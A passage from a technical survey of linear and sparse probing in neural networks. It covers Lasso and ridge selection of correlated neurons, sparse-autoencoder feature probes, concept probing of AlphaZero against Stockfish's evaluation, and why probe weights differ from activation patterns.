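Exact duplicates are rare, but strong correlation has almost the same effect. Lasso leaves a weight at zero if the coordinate's covariance with the remaining error is no larger than *t*. Suppose *t* is 0.1, and two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and covariances of 0.60 and 0.57 with the target. Lasso gives the stronger neuron a weight of 0.5. The remaining error then has a covariance of 0.57 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.095 with the weaker neuron, just under the threshold, so that neuron gets zero. On its own it would have received 0.47. With 100 examples, the difference between the two covariances has a standard error of about 0.03,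 so a new sample could easily reverse their order and lead Lasso to choose the other neuron. A zero weight therefore shows only that a neuron adds little to the ones already chosen, and the neuron may still carry the information.

Ranking neurons by ridge weight can place informative neurons too low when they are duplicates, because ridge splits the weight among them. If ten identical neurons each have a covariance of 0.6 with the target, ridge with λ/n = 0.1 gives each a weight of 0.06. A neuron with no duplicates and a covariance of 0.1 gets 0.09 and ranks above all ten.

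Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005 as a compromise. It uses both penalties:

$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Hw \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

For uncorrelated standardised coordinates, the elastic net applies the soft threshold and then divides by $1 + \lambda_2/n$, so weak coordinates still get a weight of exactly zero. For the identical pair, the squared term favours equal weights, and each neuron gets about 0.24. Strongly correlated neurons therefore tend to enter the probe together, which makes the list of selected neurons longer. The researcher also has two penalties to tune instead of one.

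### Whether the same neurons come up again

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured how much the choice of neurons varies in a real model. An earlier paper, *H-Neurons* (2025), had used L1 probes to pick out a tiny fraction of neurons as associated with hallucination, where a language model makes up a false answer. Cavus and colleagues adapted the method for Gemma 3 4B. They asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They fitted an L1 logistic probe to all 348,160 of its feed-forward neurons, the units inside each layer's main processing block.

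They checked each list of selected neurons in three ways. They looked for unselected neurons that were strongly correlated with the selected ones. They refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples (random draws of the training rows with replacement) and compared the lists. They counted how many selected neurons were also among those with the largest weights in a probe with an L2 penalty.

| Question set | Neurons selected | AUC | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Mean Jaccard overlap between bootstrap lists | Also top-ranked with L2 |
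|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 0.82 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 0.63 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, so in the least stable cases about four neurons in ten changed from one fit to the next. The low agreement with the L2 ranking is weaker evidence, since ridge gives small weights to neurons with many near-duplicates.

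A sparse probe can predict well even when the set of neurons it selects is unstable. The probe fitted on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though it shared no neurons with the probe fitted on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues conclude that L1 probes detect hallucination but do not show that the model encodes it in the selected neurons.

Blicharz and Grunwald report more stable lists, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76. They used 7,500 texts per generator and a much stronger penalty, both of which should increase stability. But they chose these settings to maximise the overlap, and any two of their fits shared about three-quarters or more of their training texts. The lists would probably overlap less if each fit used completely new texts.

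The usual remedy is stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. The researcher refits Lasso on many resampled datasets and keeps the coordinates it selects most often. Blicharz and Grunwald used a version of this, keeping only coordinates that appeared in at least 80% of 15 fits. The method can fail when two neurons are near-duplicates. If Lasso selects each one half the time, neither reaches 80%, and both are dropped. Resampling can also give the wrong selection rates. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports a simulation in which bootstrap rates differed systematically from the rates in fresh data.

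### Whether a single coordinate means anything

Even a stable list of coordinates is only useful if each coordinate has a meaning of its own, which depends on where in the network it comes from. If we rotated the axes of the residual stream and adjusted every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network would compute the same outputs, apart from details of normalisation, but each coordinate would be a mixture of the old ones. A ridge probe on the raw activations would still make the same predictions, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. A Lasso probe generally would not, because rotation can change the sum of absolute weights. For example, the weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1, but after a 45° rotation they become (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. The coordinates Lasso selects from the residual stream therefore depend on axes that may be arbitrary.

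Feed-forward neurons are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so their axes can't be rotated without changing what the network computes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues probed these neurons for this reason in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They saw no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, except through quirks of training. The grammaticality probes and Blicharz and Grunwald's probes do use residual-stream coordinates, although Blicharz and Grunwald cite earlier findings that single coordinates in BERT carry meaningful signals.

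Gurnee and colleagues used *k*-sparse probes, which directly limit the number of nonzero weights to *k*. For uncorrelated standardised coordinates, the best choice is the *k* with the largest covariances, with no shrinkage. For correlated coordinates, the best subset is hard to find because 5 neurons can be chosen from 10,000 in about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways. Simple methods score neurons one at a time, for example by the difference between their average activations on yes and no examples. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a series of probes, each restricted to the neurons with the largest weights in the previous one. For small *k*, they used an optimisation algorithm that can prove that no other subset of the candidates fits better. In every case, they then refitted a logistic probe on the chosen neurons.

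"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) tested probes that use only *k* neurons, reducing *k* from 256 to 1. It covered more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe does as well with one neuron as with 256, a single neuron tracks the property closely. If it needs many, the property is spread across several neurons.

Some properties did seem to have their own neurons, mostly in middle layers. One neuron was active on French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised that loss by only 0.2%.

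Early layers tended to spread properties over several neurons. Many single neurons separated a compound such as "social security" from its component words almost perfectly in the probing data, but in a wider sample of text the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of these neurons singled out "social security" almost perfectly, because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature.

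A probe can need several neurons even without superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A three-neuron probe would then do much better than a one-neuron probe, even though each neuron has a clear meaning.

A good score for a single neuron can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Yet less than half of its activations in the data were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the sparsest probe may leave out important neurons that are redundant in the probing data, a problem Lasso shares.

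### Probing sparse autoencoder features

If neurons respond to mixtures of things, a researcher can try to separate the mixtures before fitting the probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a value for every feature, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the active features' directions to rebuild the activation:

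$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a small transformer this way. A sparse probe on such features would have few inputs, each with a meaning a person can look up. If the features match real concepts, the probe should also need fewer examples and be less sensitive to noise.

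Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They probed the last token in the language model Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. For each dataset they took the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between yes and no examples, and fitted an L1 logistic probe to them. They compared these probes with five methods applied to the ordinary activations: L2 logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

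To avoid choosing among so many methods on the test data, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the highest validation AUC for each dataset. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test AUC of the selected methods. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, SAE probes had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC. The tests used layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, which may have slightly favoured those methods.

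They then made the task harder in three ways:

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% yes examples | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against L2 logistic regression |

Noisy labels also corrupt the validation data, so the researchers compared the probes directly in the noisy-label condition. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting in any of the three conditions.

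An earlier report by Bricken and others, which used one dataset and took each feature's highest value over all tokens in the text, had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. When they used only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6% while the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

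The features' meanings were also less reliable than their descriptions suggested. One feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 for detecting them in English text. In French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. SAE features helped reveal flaws in the datasets. In a collection of sentences labelled for grammar, one feature often marked sentences labelled grammatical as ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, this feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. Logistic regression had also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences, however, so finding the problem didn't require an SAE.

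### Later tests of SAE probes

Newer SAEs have not clearly overturned this result. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduces a design that beats older SAEs on the probing tasks of the standard benchmark SAEBench, but improves on them only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

Nobody knows which features real language models actually use, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Logistic probes detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Since the true features are known, the gap points to a weakness in the SAEs themselves, not just to poorly chosen concepts or noisy labels.

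Probes on SAE features can also score fairly well when the SAE has learned little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained some SAEs with the decoder frozen at random values. A probe on the single best feature was 70.9% accurate, against 76.6% with a fully trained SAE. With five features, the figures were 77.9% and 87.4%. Training clearly helps, but a researcher who saw only the 76.6% might credit the learned features with accuracy that is mostly available from random ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, which raises the question of whether sparsity requires SAEs.

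The results from vision models are more favourable. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers on SAE features did better than classifiers on the original activations when the test images came from a different distribution, except with ResNet. The researchers suggest that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a large image collection, may have made the classes easier to fit.

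*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that the failures of SAEs are no reason to give up sparse coding for linear probes. An SAE's encoder computes all the feature values in one quick pass. For each activation, sparse coding instead searches for a small set of features that reconstructs it. In a toy example with more concepts than dimensions, the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. When the missing pair appeared in the test data, even an SAE trained with the correct feature values failed to recover it, while sparse coding recovered all the concepts. Replacing only the encoder, by running the search with an SAE's learned dictionary of feature directions, did not close the gap, so the study identifies the dictionary as the main constraint. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when concepts outnumbered dimensions.

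## Reading a chess engine's score from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues fitted Lasso probes to AlphaZero at every layer and at many points in its training, so their study shows where in the network a chess engine's score becomes readable and when in training this happens. They released the study in 2021 and published a revised journal version in 2022. The score came from Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine that AlphaZero played in its evaluation matches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Stockfish relied on a handwritten evaluation function until 2020, when version 12 made a small neural network its main evaluator. The handwritten function suited probing because it scores features such as material and king safety separately before combining them.

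### Targets, positions and controls

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search, which uses the network to evaluate positions several moves ahead. The network takes the current position and the seven before it as input. After 20 blocks of processing, it outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's result. The probes read the 16,384 activations after each block and do not use the search.

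McGrath and colleagues took 93 targets from Stockfish 8, including scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats, and the total score for the position. The version of the total they studied most closely is the difference between the two sides, adjusted for the phase of the game. Stockfish calculates it from the current position without searching ahead. They also programmed 116 targets of their own, such as the number of passed pawns and whether a side can capture the opponent's queen.

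The positions came from 100,000 human games. McGrath and colleagues used the same positions throughout AlphaZero's training, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network. For numerical targets, they sampled 160,000 positions and used 100,000 of them to train the probes. For yes-or-no targets, they balanced the two answers, which cut the training set to as few as 50,363 positions when one answer was rare. They sampled positions rather than whole games, so training and test positions could come from the same game. This probably had little effect, because they sampled an average of only 1.6 positions per game.

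The researchers trained the probes for numerical targets to minimise the average squared error plus the Lasso penalty, which also applied to the constant term. They used the validation set to choose the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numerical targets and from 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no targets.

McGrath and colleagues ran two controls. One fitted the probes to the raw board encoding to find out what AlphaZero's processing had added. The other replaced the target with random numbers to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything, and its score was zero everywhere. In the journal version, they also use the untrained network as a baseline. This matters because even a network with random weights gives the probe more than twice as many inputs as the board encoding, which has 7,616 numbers.

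*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a similar study of AlphaZero on the board game Hex, added a control that rearranges the cells of every board in the same random way, then fits new probes to the network's activations on the scrambled boards. These boards hold the same information but lack the geometry the network learned to process.

### What became readable, and when

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score from any layer. R² began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, R² was above 0.75 after 10 blocks of the network. An R² of 0.75 means the probe's typical error is about half the score's standard deviation.

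Other targets followed different paths through the trained network:

| Target | Change in the probe's score with depth |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Rises to above 0.75 by block 10 |
| Whether the player to move is in check, or can capture the opponent's queen | Rises over the early blocks |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
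| Each side's own piece count | High everywhere, including on the raw board |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a side's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

The gradual rise for captures fits AlphaZero's design. Each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop takes several layers to reach a queen at the other end of the diagonal. The mate-threat result suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search, because a mate threat depends on what the opponent could do next.

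Many targets became much more readable around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's play was also changing quickly. The network settled on standard opening moves between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found similar curves.

Most scores stopped rising after about block 10. The later blocks may choose moves or compute things that are not among the 209 targets, and a probe can only detect the concept it is trained to predict. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) instead breaks a newer chess network's activations into sparse features without a list of concepts, then uses rule-based tests to check what each feature responds to.

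AlphaZero's weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the original experiment. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose networks include a family with AlphaZero's architecture. They probed for eight yes-or-no concepts and got plots very similar to AlphaZero's, with check becoming readable first and threats to the queens soon after. They did not probe for Stockfish's score, so their replication doesn't test the R² of 0.75, which AlphaZero's second training run does support.

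### Why a score can fall with depth

In well-trained networks, R² for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. (Imbalance compares the mix of pieces on each side and rewards having two bishops, for example.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or may keep it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read.

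Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, built a case where the correct explanation is known by training a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the position from them. During training, a ridge probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate at detecting whether White had a queen, while the accuracy of probes on the rebuilt board was still rising or had reached 100%. The rebuilt board depends only on the 32 numbers, so the information must have been in them all along. A neural network probe tracked this information more faithfully than the ridge probe. The experiment follows changes over training, not depth, but it shows that a linear probe's score can fall without any loss of information.

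A Lasso probe's score can also fall because a later layer spreads a concept over many more activations. The concept may still be linearly decodable, but the penalty discourages the probe from using the many weights needed to read it. Fitting ridge probes to the same layers would help to distinguish this from the other two explanations.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. When they probed for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 85% in early layers to 50% to 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the network's later representations drift away from human thinking. The probe results don't establish this, since a nonlinear encoding could produce the same decline. They also found a decline with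 a neural network probe, but that probe was 57% to 67% accurate on standard chess, against 77% to 86% for their sparse probe, so it may have had too few examples to learn from.

### How the penalty shaped the findings

Probes could predict either side's material from the raw board, where material is the sum of the pieces' usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). They could predict the difference in material between the two sides only after AlphaZero had trained, and they did better in later layers. This looks odd at first, because the difference is just one easily predicted sum minus the other.

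The penalty can explain this. The raw board has a 0 or 1 for each kind of piece on each square. To count one side's material exactly, a probe needs a weight of 9 for a queen on each of the 64 squares, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. Pawns can stand on only 48 squares, so the weights add up to 48 × 1 + 64 × (3 + 3 + 5 + 9) = 1,328. At λ = 0.003, the penalty is about 4. Computing the difference in material between the two sides takes weights of the same size for both, which doubles the penalty to about 8.

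Suppose that one side's material has a standard deviation of 9 points, because pieces are captured during a game, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 2 around zero. Always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of 81 for one side's material, far more than the penalty of 4 for an exact answer. For the difference, the error would be only 4, while an exact answer has a penalty of 8, so under Lasso the exact answer is worse than always predicting that the sides are level. If a later layer had one activation equal to the difference, the probe could read it with a weight of 1 and a penalty of 0.003.

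The standard deviations are made up for illustration, and the calculation assumes unscaled inputs, but the result is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' conclusion. Their probes could use only a small part of each layer, so they could read the material difference only where the network encoded it compactly.

This also affects the comparison with the raw board. Material is a large part of Stockfish's total score, and a probe with a weaker penalty could probably recover much of it from the board alone. Some of the gap between the raw board and block 10 may therefore reflect how compactly AlphaZero stores the score's components, as well as the chess calculations it has done. Ridge regression on the raw board would have been a practical extra baseline with 100,000 positions and 7,616 inputs.

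McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical channel with 64 activations, one for each square. When a player can capture the opponent's queen, the activation at the queen's square is positive and the others are zero. The sum of the 64 activations would then be positive only when the player can capture the queen. But a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss possible captures elsewhere.

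A simplified linear probe shows where the cut-off falls. Let the activation be 1 when a capture is possible, let $p$ be the share of positions with a capturable queen on a given square, and fix the constant at zero. The part of the objective that involves this square's weight is $p(1-w)^2 + \lambda|w|$, which is smallest at

$$w = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2p},\; 0\right)$$

With λ = 0.01, any square where the queen can be captured in fewer than 1 in 200 positions gets a weight of zero. A square where it can be captured in 1 in 100 positions gets 0.5, half the correct weight.

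The probes for queen captures were still accurate, so the problem had little effect on them. McGrath and colleagues suspect that it lowered the scores for Stockfish's threats term, which combines many kinds of threat all over the board. It may also explain why so many of the poorly predicted concepts involve pawns, since there are more pawns than any other kind of piece. A low score in this study is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

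### What the largest errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. They used the probe at block 10 of the fully trained network and took the positions with the largest 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

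Suppose Black has just captured White's queen with its own, and White can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts White as a queen down. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search continues through exchanges before using the evaluation. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe was picking up this look-ahead in the activations. If so, part of the gap between the probe's R² and 1 comes from positions that the two programs evaluate differently, rather than from missing information.

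McGrath and colleagues report that they found the pattern in the first combination of target, layer and checkpoint they tried, without adjusting the cut-off, so it was not the result of a long search. They do not report how often Black's queen could be captured in positions where Stockfish's score was just as bad for White but the probe was accurate. If such captures were often possible in those positions too, the pattern would be less informative. A two-dimensional map of the activations somewhat supports their explanation, because the outliers sat close together and many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained none.

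### Predicting AlphaZero's value from human concepts

The probes predict human concepts from AlphaZero's activations. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues went the other way and predicted AlphaZero's value output $v$ from a list of concept values $c$:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The fitted weights minimise the average absolute error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\hat{v}_i - v_i|$, known as the L1 loss.

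An L1 loss applies to the errors, unlike the L1 penalty in Lasso, which applies to the weights. Under an L1 loss, an error four times as large counts four times as much, rather than sixteen times as much under squared error. The loss therefore limits the influence of badly predicted positions but does not make the weights sparse. McGrath and colleagues chose it because squared error systematically underestimated the values of the pieces. They did not penalise the weights, which was hardly necessary with 100,000 positions and at most six concepts.

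When the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights gradually approached the values that chess players give these pieces, and were close to them after 128,000 steps. A second version used six of Stockfish's terms, each divided by its standard deviation. Across three training runs, the weights on material and space were the first to differ clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights on king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, about when probes began to read these terms well. The weight on imbalance rose briefly and then returned to about zero. This fits the probing result that imbalance can't be read from the last block, and suggests that imbalance contributes little directly to the network's evaluation.

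The inputs to this regression are values that Stockfish computes from the board, so the weights describe how AlphaZero's output varies with human concepts. They do not show that the network calculates its value from those concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also works from outputs, measuring how the moves favoured at each layer of a Leela network would change Stockfish 8's terms.

### What R² leaves open

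No threshold of R² establishes that a network represents a concept. McGrath and colleagues find a sharp jump in R² between layers or checkpoints more convincing than any particular value, because a jump suggests something the network has just computed.

Low scores are especially hard to interpret when the target involves judgement. Stockfish's threats term depends on which threats exist and on how much Stockfish's programmers thought each was worth. AlphaZero might detect every threat but weight them differently from Stockfish. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson found a similar difference within Stockfish, whose neural network evaluates king safety differently from its handwritten function.

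A high probe score does not show how much the concept matters to the network's play. In a 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time without positions that had a particular feature, and measured how much weaker it became. It lost 21.7 points of Elo, the usual measure of chess strength, without positions where only one side had two bishops, and 10.0 points without those where only one side had two knights. Probes on the normal network had read the two features almost equally well. Across all six features, the correlation between a ridge probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69, a rough estimate with so few features.

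Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a much larger gap between what probes can read and how a network plays. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, in positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. L1 probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. The share of best moves, however, rose from 14.4% at ratings below 1200 to 89.4% at ratings of 1800–1999. Retraining only the output layer, separately for each concept, raised the share below 1200 to 82.8%, so the activations at low ratings already contained enough information for much better moves.

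McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may read something that is only correlated with the target. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule this out, because the two are usually correlated there too. Testing for it requires an intervention, and they see difficulties with the obvious ones. Changing the board rarely changes one concept alone. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the activations would test whether the network uses what the probe reads, but it could also put the network in a state that no real position produces, where its later computations may make no sense.

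## What a probe's weights mean

The size of a neuron's weight in a probe doesn't show whether the neuron encodes the target, even when the probe predicts the target well. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this for linear models that predict what a person is seeing or doing from brain recordings. A recording channel with no information about the target can get a large weight, and one that has such information can get a small weight. Neuroscientists had often assumed that the channels with the largest weights encode the target, which the paper calls a widespread misconception. The same mathematics applies to neurons in an artificial network.

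### A neuron that only cancels noise

Suppose neuron 1 responds to both the quality of an essay and its length, and neuron 2 responds only to length. Quality is the signal *s* that the probe should predict, and length is a distractor *d*. Assume that the two are uncorrelated and that each has variance 1:

$$h_1 = s + d, \qquad h_2 = d$$

The best weights are (1, −1), because $h_1 - h_2 = s$, and they give an R² of 1. Neuron 2 gets as large a weight as neuron 1, even though a probe using only neuron 2 would have an R² of 0. Its negative weight subtracts the effect of length from neuron 1's activation, and doesn't mean that neuron 2 responds to bad essays.

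Small changes to the example make the weights even more misleading. If neuron 2's activation is only $d/10$, its weight becomes −10, ten times as large in magnitude as the weight of the neuron that carries the signal. If neuron 2 also carries half the signal, so that $h_2 = s/2 + d$, the best weights are (2, −2). Neuron 2 then has a negative weight even though its activation rises with quality.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that a weight reflects what an input contributes in the context of the rest of the model. If neuron 2 were missing from the original example, the best weight for neuron 1 would drop from 1 to 0.5, even though neuron 1 would respond to quality exactly as before.

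### Filter and pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the target from the activations. They contrast it with the pattern, which describes how each activation changes when the extracted quantity changes. To find the pattern, write the centred activations as a multiple of the probe's prediction $\hat{y} = w \cdot h$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the prediction:

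$$h = a\,\hat{y} + \varepsilon$$

Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{y}$ removes the remainder and leaves $\text{cov}(h, \hat{y}) = a\,\text{var}(\hat{y})$. Since $\hat{y}$ is a weighted sum of the activations, the left side equals $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The pattern is therefore

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\text{var}(\hat{y})}$$

In the essay example, neuron 1 has variance 2, neuron 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

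$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The prediction has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). One more unit of quality raises neuron 1's activation by one unit and doesn't change neuron 2's.

An OLS probe's weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $c$ holds each activation's covariance with the target. The pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$, which equals $c$, so a researcher can compute it up to scale, one neuron at a time, without fitting a probe. The weights and the pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

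Haufe and colleagues tested how well weights and patterns recover a known signal pattern. They simulated 64 channels on a square grid, with the signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners and a much stronger distractor in the upper-left and upper-right. They fitted logistic probes to 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, then correlated the weights and patterns with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for unpenalised weights, 0.65 for weights with an L1 penalty and 0.76 for weights with an L2 penalty. For the patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99.

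All three kinds of probe gave large weights to the upper-right corner, which contained no signal, and these weights were highly stable across datasets. So even if a sparse probe selects the same neurons when refitted on new samples, those neurons may carry no signal.

Brain recordings allow a check that neural networks don't, because physics determines how a current at one point in the brain spreads across the scalp. For five components of recordings from one person at rest, a single source in the brain could reproduce the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

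### What penalties do to the weights

In the essay example, a ridge penalty shrinks the misleading weight on neuron 2 but does not remove it. With λ/n = 1, the weights are (0.4, −0.2). For any λ, the weight on neuron 2 is −1/(1 + λ/n) times the weight on neuron 1, so the probe's direction approaches (1, 0) as the penalty grows.

Lasso reduces neuron 2's weight to zero at a finite penalty. It minimises half the mean squared error plus μ times the sum of absolute weights, which gives weights of (1 − 2μ, 3μ − 1) for small μ. The second weight reaches zero at μ = 1/3.

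The table shows how well these probes predict. The "rescaled" column is the R² after multiplying the predictions by the best constant, which removes the effect of shrinkage. The last column is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues' formula gives for each probe, scaled so that neuron 1's entry is 1.

| Probe | Weights | R² | Rescaled R² | Pattern from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
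| Ridge, λ/n = 1 | (0.40, −0.20) | 0.60 | 0.80 | (1, 0.33) |
| Ridge, λ/n = 9 | (0.09, −0.01) | 0.17 | 0.55 | (1, 0.47) |
| Lasso, μ = 1/3 | (0.33, 0) | 0.44 | 0.50 | (1, 0.50) |

Making the weights easier to read makes the prediction worse here. The weights show directly that only neuron 1 carries the signal if neuron 2 has a weight of zero, but neuron 1 alone can't reach an R² above 0.5. A stronger distractor lowers that limit. If the distractor had variance 9, neuron 1 alone would reach an R² of at most 0.1, while the weights (1, −1) would still predict perfectly.

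As the penalty brings the weights closer to (1, 0), the pattern computed from them (last column) wrongly moves further away. A penalised probe's prediction still contains some of the distractor, and the pattern reflects everything in the prediction, so it includes neuron 2. The covariance between the activations and the target is (1, 0) at any penalty, so it is the safer choice here.

Haufe and colleagues still call regularisation indispensable when data are scarce, because better predictions on new data also give a better pattern. They object to treating a sparse set of weights as a sparse set of neurons that carry the target. If ten neurons have identical activations, Lasso can keep just one, but the pattern has equal entries for all ten. In the essay example, both weights are nonzero, but the pattern has only one nonzero entry. A researcher who expects only a few neurons to carry the target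 can put the L1 penalty on the pattern instead, by using Lasso to predict the activations from $\hat{y}$.

### The difference of means

For a yes-or-no target, the difference of means is the pattern, since it is proportional to the covariance with the target, as noted earlier.

In the essay example, suppose *s* is 1 for good essays and −1 for bad ones, in equal numbers, so its variance is still 1. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), while the regression weights are still (1, −1). If length is normally distributed, classifying essays by their position along the difference of means is 84% accurate. Classifying them by their position along the regression direction is always correct.

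The two directions differ because activations vary within each class. In the example, length makes both neurons' activations rise and fall together, and the regression direction rotates to cancel this shared variation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the filter rotates further from the pattern as such correlations grow, while the difference of means does not change. This fits the comparison by Gao and colleagues described earlier, in which mean-difference directions were the most stable but the least accurate.

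Fel and colleagues place both directions in one family. For a direction $v$, let $R^2(v)$ be the share of the target's variance that the activations' position along $v$ predicts, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of that position. They maximise

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma}$$

This gives the regression direction at γ = 0 and the difference of means at γ = 1. As γ grows, the direction approaches the top principal component, which does not depend on the target.

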